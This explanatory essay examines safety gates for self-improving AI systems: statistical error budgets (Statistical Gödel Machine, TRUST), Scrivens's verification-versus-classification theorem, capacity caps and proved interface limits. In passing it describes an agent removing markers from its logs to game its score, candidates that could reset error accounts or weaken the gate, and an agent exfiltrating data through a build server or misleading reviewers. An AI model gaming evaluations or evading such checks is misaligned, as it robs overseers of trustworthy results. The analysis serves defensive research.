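Zayx Shawn's *PACE* (2026) tests each candidate separately with an e-value. Shawn argues that correcting for the number of rounds is unnecessary, and that one such correction was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. The guarantee therefore covers each decision, not the whole run. If each decision has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a worthless candidate and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of thirty such candidates could be as high as 79 percent.

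The Statistical Gödel Machine sets a limit for the whole run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, first published the design in 2025 and revised it heavily in 2026. Their gate has an error budget, say 0.05, which is the highest acceptable probability of ever adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent it replaces. Each attempt to confirm a candidate uses part of the budget, whether or not the candidate passes. In the revised experiments, attempt *k* gets

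α*ₖ* = 0.05 / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

α*ₖ* is 0.025 for the first candidate, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. With an e-value, the capital has to reach 1/α*ₖ*, which is 40 for the first candidate and 2,200 for the tenth.

The proof that the budget holds is short.

1. Before attempt *k*, the gate fixes the candidate, the incumbent and the level α*ₖ*. Only then does it draw fresh test cases.
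2. Whatever happened earlier, if this candidate is no better than the incumbent, the test accepts it with a probability of at most α*ₖ*.
3. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This rule, the union bound, holds even if the events depend on one another.
4. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] = 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the levels add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 + …), which never exceeds 0.05.

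The third step matters because a self-improving system bases its next candidate on earlier results, so its attempts are not independent. If the score also keeps the same meaning throughout, and the system installs exactly the version it tested, there is at least a 95 percent chance that its true score never falls.

The 2025 algorithm did not meet the conditions of this argument, because it carried the gambler's winnings over from one candidate to the next. A worthless candidate could therefore be accepted on evidence from a good predecessor. The revised tests reset the capital to 1 for each candidate. Wu and colleagues also corrected the early results. The 2025 paper reported a certified gain of 5.51 points on an image-recognition benchmark, but they now explain that this figure came from a different baseline and that the properly paired gain was 1.54 points. They no longer count two other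 reported acceptances, because the published bounds do not support them. The team misapplied its own gate, which is a reason to have someone else check the implementation.

### What the budget achieved

The main numerical experiment has the advantage that the true value of every candidate is known. The system computes 36 integrals, which are areas under curves, by dividing each curve into intervals. A configuration is one of seven possible numbers of intervals, and its score is the share of integrals it computes to within a set tolerance. Each candidate is one or two steps above or below the current configuration in the list of seven. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds with each gate.

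At a tolerance of 0.001, a gate that relied on a short screening test adopted at least one bad change in 76.5 percent of trajectories. The Statistical Gödel Machine adopted none. Its average final score was 77.66 percent, compared with 75.82 percent for screening alone, and it used about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. The final scores were close because later rounds of screening often repaired earlier mistakes.

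A gate that tested each candidate at the 5 percent level, with no error budget for the whole run, also made no errors, scored 77.68 percent and cost slightly less. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even screening alone made no errors and matched the score of the other two methods at less than a third of the Statistical Gödel Machine's cost. The experiment is therefore good evidence that confirming candidates on fresh cases helps, but not that a shared error budget does.

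The budget made more difference in a synthetic experiment in which many candidates had no effect. Testing each candidate separately led to at least one false acceptance in 3.35 to 3.95 percent of trajectories, and the shared budget reduced this to 0.15 to 0.20 percent. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that would not have affected the score. The budget also blocked many good changes. When the largest possible improvement was 10 points, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per trajectory, compared with 1.30 for separate tests.

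Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on a real image classifier over two rounds. The first candidate had trained further at a lower learning rate (the size of the steps in training). On 25,000 paired draws, it alone was right 3,941 times and the incumbent alone 954 times, so the gate installed it. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher than the incumbent during development, but on fresh draws it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the gate kept the incumbent. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the rejected candidate scored 0.04 points higher than the incumbent, so the gate may have wrongly rejected a slight improvement.

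### The price of certifying a small gain

How many trials does a gate need to recognise a real improvement of two points? One answer uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to stray from its true value and requires no assumption about how the measurements vary. Each paired trial gives a difference between −1 and 1. If *g* is the true gain, α the level of the test and *m* the acceptable chance of missing the improvement, it is enough to have

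*n* ≥ 2 × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/*m*))² / *g*²

paired trials. For the tenth attempt with a total budget of 0.05, α is 0.05/110. A gate that should accept the improvement 90 percent of the time has *m* = 0.10, and *g* is 0.02.

- √ln(2,200) ≈ 2.774
- √ln(10) ≈ 1.517
- *n* ≥ 2 × 4.291² / 0.0004 ≈ 92,000

This number is large mainly because the gain is small. Halving the gain multiplies the number of trials by four. The shared budget matters much less, since the first attempt would already need about 59,000 trials and the hundredth about 126,000.

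Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, since it allows for the most variable results possible. Suppose the two versions differ on only 10 percent of tasks, with the candidate alone right on 6 percent and the incumbent alone right on 4 percent. A test for paired right-or-wrong answers would need roughly 5,300 trials, by the usual normal approximation.

Whether that is practical depends on the task. In the image experiment, 25,000 paired draws took about half a minute, compared with four hours of training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, running a coding agent on 60 tasks cost $350. At that rate, running both versions on 5,300 tasks would cost about $62,000, and on 92,000 tasks over $1 million. SWE-bench Verified also has only 500 tasks, so the gate would soon run out of fresh ones.

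Requiring evidence can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt may use at most a fixed number of fresh win-or-lose trials, and the levels add up to a finite budget, then the gate accepts only finitely many changes, even if the system runs forever and keeps producing good candidates. The theorem gives no useful estimate of when the gate will stop accepting changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about harnesses, which are the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. It proposes a validation rule under which adopted changes are reliable, and finds that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far such a system can improve.

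### What candidates must not be able to change

The union-bound proof assumes that nothing interferes with the test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the test data, the gate and the error accounts in a protected verification layer, which no candidate may change. The error accounts need this protection as much as the gate does, because a candidate that could reset the count of attempts to zero each time would make every test run at the level of 0.025. After 40 attempts the levels would add up to 1, and the union bound would no longer limit the probability of error.

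The system must also not know which test cases the gate has drawn until it has chosen its candidate, or the proof fails. In the image experiment, the operating system supplied the random draws only after the rules and the candidate were fixed. The programs recorded every draw and result, and compared the installed model's digital fingerprint with that of the model that had passed.

Other designs also separate the safeguards from the agent. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that can edit its own harness but not the interface it acts through, the sandboxes, or the check that rejects edits outside the harness. A separate scan looks for signs that the agent gamed its evaluation. The statistical guarantee depends on this isolation but can't ensure it, and the isolation can fail in practice.

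Protecting the checking code from edits is also not enough if the score relies on evidence that the candidate produces. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers from its logs did not edit the checking functions, and its score would have risen as reliably on fresh tasks as on old ones. A statistical gate could therefore have certified that change even if the agent had been unable to edit the gate.

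### TRUST and the share of bad changes

Limiting the chance of even one mistake is strict, and it becomes stricter as attempts accumulate. Gao, Qi and Cui designed TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing) to limit the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, which they call the false evolution rate. If a run accepts ten changes and one is bad, its share is 10 percent. A run that accepts nothing counts as zero.

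TRUST also allows small losses, because it counts a change as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least a margin ε. The main experiments set ε at 10 points. With a budget *q* of 0.30, the theorem guarantees that on average no more than 30 percent of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more.

Each test reduces the budget by its level divided by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. If a budget of 0.30 is spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round may use 0.01. Before any change is accepted, this allows a test at level 0.01, which requires an e-value of at least 100. After four acceptances, the same 0.01 allows a level of 0.05, which requires an e-value of only 20, though a cap keeps the level from rising too far. The gate can be more lenient because a bad change accepted after four others makes up at most one fifth of the final list. Each reduction therefore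 covers the most that its test can add to the expected share of bad changes, and the reductions never total more than the budget.

In TRUST, a language model reads each proposed change and the history of the run, and suggests using more of the error budget on promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if these suggestions are poor, because the model sets the significance level before each test and can't exceed the budget. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues ran TRUST without the language model's help, the final score was about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

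TRUST draws 40 tasks per round from a fixed pool of 200 and puts them back afterwards. After ten rounds, the agent will have received feedback on about 89 percent of the pool, so most of the evidence in later rounds comes from tasks that have already influenced the candidates. TRUST corrects for this by raising the standard slightly whenever a task may be a repeat. The correction, β, was 0.01 in the main experiments, which assumes that a candidate whose score really drops by at least 10 points will still appear to lose at least 8 points on average on repeated tasks.

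The theorem holds only if this is true in every round, and Gao and colleagues do not know how to determine the right β from data. Their experiment with the same 20 questions produced a gap of nearly 27 points between the reused and the new questions. That experiment was a deliberate stress test with far more reuse than the main experiments, and it measured the build-up over ten rounds, so it doesn't refute the main experiments' allowance of two points per test. But it suggests that an agent that can store test answers in its memory could violate the assumption by a wide margin.

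The main experiments used two language models on each of three benchmarks. HotpotQA and DROP consist of questions about texts, and APPS consists of programming problems. Every gate had five runs in each of the six settings. The table gives averages over the settings and includes two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine that use different inequalities.

| Gate | Gain in test score (points) | Accepted changes that did not improve it | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
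|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST reduced the share of changes that failed to improve the score from 45.59 to 2.78 percent and finished slightly ahead of the greedy gate. Its guarantee is much weaker than this result, since it allows a share of 30 percent and ignores losses below 10 points. The 2.78 percent comes from only two of the 30 runs, so the true rate is uncertain. PACE, which has no guarantee for the run as a whole, made even fewer mistakes, though it also accepted fewer good changes.

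The starting agents contained deliberate faults. One, for example, had instructions to answer every question with the first title it saw. Repairing such faults produces gains large enough for a strict gate to detect on 40 tasks, which probably explains how TRUST could reject about 86 percent of the improving candidates and still finish first. An agent that was already good would have fewer gains of this size available.

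TRUST's advantage over the Statistical Gödel Machine seems to come largely from tolerating losses, and not just from counting errors as a share. With 40 tasks, the Hoeffding version of the Statistical Gödel Machine could accept a candidate on the first attempt only if the observed gain was above 32 points. But TRUST did no better when it had to meet the same criterion. Gao and colleagues varied its margin on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and with a margin of zero it accepted nothing in any run.

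A separate architecture, SEA, combines tests that allow early stopping with a budget for errors. Its designer, Biswa Sengupta, tested it on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He reports in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) that it raised the number solved from 29 to 34 with one model and from 24 to 28 with another. Each result comes from a single run. Wu and colleagues point out that the combined system, whose changes can alter the distribution of its own data, has not been proved safe.

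### Small losses that add up

A margin makes a gate usable, but it applies separately to each change, so losses can add up. If a gate allows a loss of one point per change, twenty accepted changes can lower an agent's score from 80 to 60 percent without any of them counting as an error. With TRUST's margin of 10 points, three changes that each lose nine points would lower the score by 27. Even a tie raises TRUST's e-value in the candidate's favour, because matching the incumbent is well above the limit of a 10-point loss. A gambler who stakes half the capital each time would multiply it almost ninefold over 40 ties on fresh tasks.

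Such losses did not build up in the main experiments, but they did when the margin was larger. In the HotpotQA setting, raising the margin from 10 to 15 points meant that 58 percent of accepted changes failed to improve the score, up from 10 percent. The largest fall during a run grew from 0.02 to 5.3 points, and the final gain stayed the same.

Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep, a gradual decline over a series of approvals that each look acceptable. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied it for medical software that keeps learning, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, published in *Biometrics* in 2021). In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without error-rate guarantees. Two policies with such guarantees controlled it and still approved most useful changes.

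One remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version as well as with the incumbent. If no candidate may score more than two points below the version that people first approved, twenty changes can lose no more than two points in total, apart from errors in the tests. Milawa applies the same idea by comparing every new proof checker with Level 1. The fixed version has to run on the new tasks each time, which adds to the testing, and later improvements can still be lost unless people replace the fixed version with a better one.

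### An average of a declared score

Even with a valid test and a protected gate, a certificate from the Statistical Gödel Machine or TRUST covers only the average of a declared score on a declared distribution of cases. It compares the current candidate with the current incumbent. Wu and colleagues state that their method doesn't recover the Gödel machine's guarantee about the value of all later rewrites.

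The distribution a certificate covers can be narrow. In the image experiment, the gate drew new cases for each candidate from a pool of 49,968 images. The proof therefore holds even though the same image might appear twice, but the certificate applies only to accuracy on that pool. A system that learned the pool's peculiarities could keep earning valid certificates without getting better at recognising other images.

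*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that earlier methods for medical software control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for a coding agent, since users bring harder problems to a better agent. Starting a new error budget for each period doesn't solve this, and it removes the limit on errors over the system's whole life.

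As with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rare disasters hardly affect an average score. A candidate that deleted a user's files once in 10,000 tasks would do so about nine times in 92,000 trials, but counting each deletion as a failed task would lower its score by only 0.01 percentage points.

A limit on such failures requires a separate test. If a candidate fails at rate *p*, its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So *n* trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. To support a limit of one deletion in 10,000 tasks, a candidate would need 30,000 trials without a deletion. If it were the tenth candidate under a shared error budget of 0.05, the 3 would become 7.7, and it would need 77,000 trials.

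## Self-improving systems that combine proved limits with measured performance

A hybrid gate adopts a candidate only if a proof shows that the candidate stays within a formal limit and tests show that it performs better than the incumbent. For a coding agent, a proof that it has no means of deleting a user's files would replace the 30,000 trials needed to show that it rarely does so. Performance is tested because a proof that the agent writes better programs would need a formal definition of a better program, while a few thousand paired tasks can give a fair estimate of the improvement.

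In a hybrid gate, a high score can't make up for a missing proof. The proof uses none of the error budget, and if its model is right, it is as reliable for the ten-thousandth candidate as for the first. The drawback is that the gate rejects every candidate that either the proof requirement or the performance test would reject.

### Two conditions for safe self-improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that testing alone can't keep a self-improving system safe indefinitely. The system in his model proposes one change after another to its own parameters. At step *n*, δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts a candidate if the candidate is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) is the chance that it accepts a candidate if the candidate is safe. He sets two conditions:

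- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite (bounded risk).
- TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite (unbounded utility).

The first condition is meant to give the system a real chance of never adopting an unsafe change. A gate violates this condition if it lets through 1 percent of unsafe candidates forever. The second condition excludes a gate that grows so strict that it eventually accepts nothing. "Utility" here means only the number of safe changes the gate accepts. Neither condition requires a change to improve anything, so a gate that meets both still needs a performance test.

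Scrivens's impossibility theorem concerns gates that use measured features to classify each candidate as safe or unsafe. It assumes that any set of features a safe candidate may have could also belong to an unsafe one. It also limits how strongly any features can favour safety, and it requires δₙ to fall at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1. Under these assumptions, the second condition must fail.

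Suppose a single feature follows one bell curve for safe candidates and another for unsafe ones, with the peaks one standard deviation apart.

1. A general inequality (Hölder's) gives TPRₙ ≤ 2.72 × δₙ^(2/3), whatever rule the gate uses.
2. The designers set δₙ = 1/*n*², which has a finite sum.
3. TPRₙ is then at most 2.72/*n*^(4/3), which also has a finite sum.

In this example, the best possible classifier accepts 9.2 percent of safe candidates if it is allowed to accept 1 percent of unsafe ones. If it is allowed to accept only one unsafe candidate in a million, it accepts about 0.009 percent of safe ones. Scrivens calculates that over a million steps, with the δₙ adding up to 1, such a gate accepts at most 87 safe changes on average. A verifier that accepted half of all safe candidates would accept 500,000.

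### Whether a designer must accept the assumptions

A designer can let δₙ fall more slowly, for example as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), which still has a finite sum. Scrivens grants that the best classifier may then satisfy both conditions, and in the bell-curve example it does. Progress would still be slow, because the limit of 87 applies however the designer spreads the risk over the million steps.

A better solution is to collect more evidence on later candidates. The theorem applies only if the information in the features stays bounded, but a gate that runs its candidates can always run them for longer. Suppose every unsafe candidate fails at least 5 percent of randomly drawn test cases and safe candidates never fail. The gate then needs 270 cases for the thousandth candidate and 539 for the millionth to bring δₙ down to 1/*n*², and it accepts every safe candidate. Both conditions hold without any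 proof about the candidate. Wu and colleagues' theorem that a statistical gate accepts only finitely many changes depends on a similar restriction, a fixed maximum number of trials per attempt. Testing can't deal in this way with a candidate that fails once in a billion cases, so a proof is much more useful there.

The theorem also covers only continuous parameters. Scrivens lists discrete changes among the cases where it may not apply, and an agent that edits its own Python code makes such changes. He also says that a classifier may be good enough for a short run of perhaps 100 steps with a generous risk budget.

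### What the ball verifier proves

Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that accepts only small changes to a controller already known to be safe. In the main experiment, the controller is a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles.

1. Run the starting controller on 100 fixed pairs of start and target positions, and record the smallest distance to any obstacle. This is the margin *m*, here 0.326.
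2. Find a number *L* such that changing the parameters by a distance *x* shifts the robot's path by at most *L* × *x*. Here *L* is 44.57.
3. Accept a candidate if its parameters lie within *r* = *m*/*L* ≈ 0.0073 of the starting controller's.

An accepted candidate's path differs from the original by less than *m*, so it can't reach an obstacle. The accepted candidates form a ball around the starting controller, and checking a candidate takes a single distance calculation.

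The proof shows that on those 100 pairs, in that simulation, the robot's centre never enters any of the three obstacles. It does not cover other starting positions or obstacles that have moved. It also does not show that the robot reaches its target, since a robot that stood still would satisfy the proved property.

Even this guarantee depends on *L*. Scrivens obtained the value above by trying 300 changes to the parameters and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5, so it is a measured estimate with a safety factor, not a proven bound. He also gives analytical bounds for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but they make the ball smaller. For a 240-parameter controller in that set of experiments, the radius fell from 0.0262 to 0.0021.

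The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the verifier because the overlap assumption fails. The verifier checks all the parameters, and the ball contains safe candidates but no unsafe ones. This check is a yes-or-no classification, so the theorem would not prevent an ordinary classifier with the same information from learning the same boundary. Unlike that classifier, the verifier comes with an argument for where the boundary lies. Scrivens concludes that designers should build safety gates "on verification, not classification", but the theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that a gate with too little information about each candidate can't be both safe and productive forever.

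### The test of eighteen classifiers

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen classifiers on the robot controller. Three of them were gates designed for the task, which ran for 500 steps. Random changes to a safe controller left it safe about 19 percent of the time.

| Gate | Unsafe candidates accepted | Safe candidates accepted |
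|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Neural network, retrained every 50 steps | 2% | 1% |
| Adaptive safety boundary | 9% | 5% |

The other fifteen combined standard methods with different descriptions of the parameters. One deep network classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but on new examples it accepted safe candidates only about 1.3 times as often as unsafe ones. None of the eighteen met both conditions.

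This is good evidence that a controller's safety is hard to judge from its parameters with so few examples. It is a weak test of the theorem, because no finite run can show that a sum is infinite, and any gate with a constant error rate violates the first condition whether or not the candidates overlap. Running the controller worked better. Scrivens also tried three methods from safe reinforcement learning, and two of them accepted no unsafe candidates when they could use the full simulation. The full simulation is far slower than the ball verifier, though. In the main experiment, a full safety check took 410 milliseconds and a distance check took 0.01 milliseconds.

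The ball verifier accepted all 500 of its candidates, and none was unsafe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. These changes were about one thirtieth the size of those given to the classifiers. When Scrivens gave the verifier changes of the larger size, it accepted none.

The verifier becomes part of a hybrid gate when the system also searches the ball for controllers that perform better. Scrivens's system adopts the best-scoring controller it finds, runs the full safety check again and draws a new ball around it. Each new ball renews the guarantee, much as each step of an inductive proof preserves an invariant. After ten balls, the robot's performance rose by 10.4 percent on average over five runs. A simulated robot arm also improved in all five runs.

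With obstacles added to the arm's workspace, the limit began to restrict improvement. In the run that Scrivens shows in detail, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the reward stopped rising after the sixth ball. In one of the five runs, the verifier accepted six unsafe candidates in 400 checks. A sound verifier accepts none, so some estimate used to compute the ball for those checks must have been wrong.

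Scrivens also applied the method to fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, again with an estimated *L*. The model counted as safe if it gave acceptable answers to a list of adversarial prompts. With ten prompts, 42 full checks found no violation. With fifty prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed. Scrivens presents the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not of the model's safety, and says the guarantee doesn't depend on which prompts are used. That is hard to accept, because the model at the end of the fifty-prompt run also failed the safety check.

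Neither paper appears to have gone through peer review. The Zenodo repository's entry for *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) lists it as a preprint by an independent researcher, and the theory paper mentions journal submission only as a possibility.

### A cap on what a system can learn to do

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) places its formal limit on capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns a learning system can fit. The paper measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the system's family of predictors can label with every possible combination of yes and no. For example, the family of rules that label every number above some threshold yes, and the rest no, has a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either label, depending on the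 threshold, but no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no. A system that can fit any pattern will also fit its test data, so the fit is little evidence of how the system will do on new cases.

Their two-gate rule accepts a change only if it meets both of these requirements:

- The error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- Every predictor the changed system could choose belongs to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

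Here ε limits how far the measured error of any predictor in the family can be from its true error, except with a small stated probability. The rule doubles ε because the incumbent's measured error may be too high by ε while the candidate's is too low by ε. Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 40 percent, the best predictor in the family has a true error of 10 percent, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 30 changes.

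Because ε applies to the whole family at once, the gate can keep reusing the same validation data, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine has to draw fresh cases. But the designers must fix the family and the thresholds before seeing the data, and the guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same distribution.

This convenience requires a lot of validation data. Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*) for *n* validation cases and an error probability of δ. With *K* = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases, ε is about 3.6 percentage points, so the measured error has to fall by more than 7 points. Reducing ε to half a point takes about 520,000 cases. Large neural networks have far higher capacities, and no realistic validation set would be enough for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often do much better on new data than worst-case bounds suggest. They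 present the cap as necessary for a guarantee and do not claim that large networks fail.

Their main theorem says that a self-modifying system can learn reliably from limited data, whatever the distribution, if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. The first version of the paper capped the VC dimension of each family of predictors separately, which does not cap that of their union. A later version, retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects this. For example, a family that contains one program has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that moves from one program to the next may be able to reach every possible program. Much the same is true of a coding agent that rewrites itself. Wang and colleagues say that how to usefully measure the capacity of systems that change several parts at once is still an open problem.

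In the numerical experiment on changes to a system's family of predictors, the two-gate rule accepted a few early changes and then stopped, with lower error on test data. Policies without the cap kept making the system more complex, and their results on new data got worse. The experiment illustrates overfitting in a simple learner and does not involve agents built on language models.

A capacity limit helps make test results trustworthy, but it doesn't forbid any particular behaviour. For example, a program that deletes every file it finds has very little capacity, so the limit would not rule it out. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theory to safety training and argues that if a system's capacity grows without bound, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise to new situations. A limit would then be necessary for correcting the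 system reliably, though people would still have to supply the right corrections. The guarantee also requires a protected gate, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a system free to edit the gate may have reason to weaken the limit. They do not claim to have solved this problem.

### A small demonstration in chemistry

*The Darwin–Gödel Discovery Machine*, presented in 2025, describes a system with two loops. The inner loop varies molecules, scores them and keeps those that satisfy fixed constraints. The outer loop is meant to change the discovery procedure, with statistical safeguards that limit the risk of harmful changes.

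The demonstration started from four molecules and used docking, a computer estimate of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. More negative values mean stronger binding. The median estimate went from −4.457 to −5.422 kcal/mol, and every molecule remained chemically valid. If the estimates were exact, binding would be about five times as strong at room temperature, but docking estimates are often off by more than one kcal/mol.

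The gain came from the inner loop, which changes molecules and not the system. The paper leaves further development of the outer loop to future work, so the result offers little evidence about safe self-modification. It does show a hard constraint and a score used together on a small scale. A program can check the constraint, which is chemical validity, but a valid molecule may still be poisonous.

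### A world model, a specification and a verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something much more ambitious in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The verifier may give a formal proof or a weaker assurance, such as a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Scrivens's robot is a small example, with the simulation as the world model, the obstacles as the specification and the distance check as the verifier.

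The world model has to cover every possible future effect relevant to the specification. Critics object that nobody can describe the world, or harm, well enough for this. Suppose the specification says that an AI system advising biologists must never help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The world model would have to predict what an unfamiliar genetic sequence does in the human body and what readers will do with the advice, and the specification would have to define "help" and "dangerous". If either leaves something out, the harm can still happen even if the proof is valid. Faster theorem provers wouldn't solve this, because they wouldn't supply the missing knowledge of biology and people.

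Defenders of the proposal reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system, and that the model should, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. For instance, a proof that a robot arm never hits anyone can use a model in which a person may move in any direction at up to some maximum speed. The model then doesn't have to predict how people will behave, but the arm will often stop unnecessarily.

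This reply is convincing where harm has a simple physical description and the system can always do something safe, such as stopping. It is much less convincing for a system that gives advice, because a model in which readers might do anything with an answer would make almost every useful answer unsafe, and a narrower model would again require predicting what people do.

Progress since 2024 has mostly been on parts of the problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model of their environment while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods for measuring the error of such simplifications and for guaranteeing that a change of policy is safe, but describes the combination as a vision. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which cites 163 works, warns that accurate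 predictions don't make a world model safe. Errors in observation, memory or evaluation can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. Yu also identifies the measurements researchers still need to connect a model's behaviour with safety in operation, which is the connection critics mainly doubt.

### A coding agent behind a fixed interface

For a narrower task, designers can prove a limit on what an agent's interface permits and use tests to measure how useful the agent is. Suppose a company's self-improving coding agent can act only through a broker, a small program that the agent can't change. The broker accepts only requests to read a project file, write a file in a working folder, run tests in an isolated environment, or propose a change that a person may merge into the project. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working system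 with a similar rule, under which no action takes effect without a token from a separate control layer.

The designers prove as an invariant that the broker changes no project file outside the working folder and opens no network connection, whatever requests the agent sends and in whatever order. The proof has to account for details such as a file in the working folder that links to a file elsewhere, so the broker must check where each write would end up. The proof also has to cover the isolated environment, because the tests run code the agent wrote.

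The proof covers any sequence of requests, so it holds for every candidate, however the candidate reasons. Building verified software takes a lot of work, but the designers do it only once, for the broker and the environment. After that, the gate only has to confirm that each candidate runs behind an unaltered copy of the broker.

A paired statistical test, like the Statistical Gödel Machine's, checks whether the candidate is useful. For example, if on 5,300 fresh tasks the candidate solves 318 that the incumbent fails, and the incumbent solves 212 that the candidate fails, the evidence is strong enough to accept the candidate.

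| Possible harm | Proved limit on the interface | Test of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes project files outside the working folder | Prevents it | Not needed |
| The agent sends private data over the network itself | Prevents it | Not needed |
| The new version solves fewer tasks | No protection | Usually detects it |
| The agent proposes code with a rare security flaw | No protection | Misses it unless the tests look for such flaws |
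| The agent puts a password into a proposed change | No protection | Misses it if the program works |
| The agent describes a bad change in a way that misleads the reviewer | No protection | Misses it if only the code counts |
| Another program runs a file that the agent wrote | No protection | Misses it if the test setup lacks that program |

The last four pass both parts of the gate. Suppose the new version introduces a security flaw in one of every 2,000 changes. Its changes for the 5,300 test tasks would contain two or three such flaws, and none would lower the score if the programs gave the right outputs. If the agent proposed 500 changes a week and reviewers missed the flaws, the company would add about 13 flaws to its software each year.

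The last row illustrates the dispute over world models on a small scale. Suppose the company's build server has network access and runs any configuration file it finds in the working folder. The agent could write a file that makes the server send out private data. The theorem would still be true, because the broker would have opened no connection. The designers could add the server to their model and prove that it never runs files from that folder, but only if they knew about the server.

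They could also narrow the interface. Some restrictions, such as requiring the agent to write in a language that rules out certain memory errors, would barely reduce its usefulness. Others, such as barring it from proposing changes, would stop it from improving the company's software as well as from adding flaws to it.

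## How AI companies check models that help to build their successors

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, already use their models for much of the work of building new ones. Both companies decide what to release based on tests and human judgement. Formal proof could support a few parts of this process, mainly the controls on what a model can access.

### How much of the research the models do

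In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure is based on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26 percent figure is for August, up from below 1 percent in February. Claude collaborated with people or led in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

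Claude models made these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A separate model helps little if both tend to misjudge Claude's contribution in the same direction.

The 26 percent is a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose work is measured by the time it takes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude also doubled the speed of another 64 percent, on which it collaborates, research would be about 2.4 times as fast.

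In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announces an "automated research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

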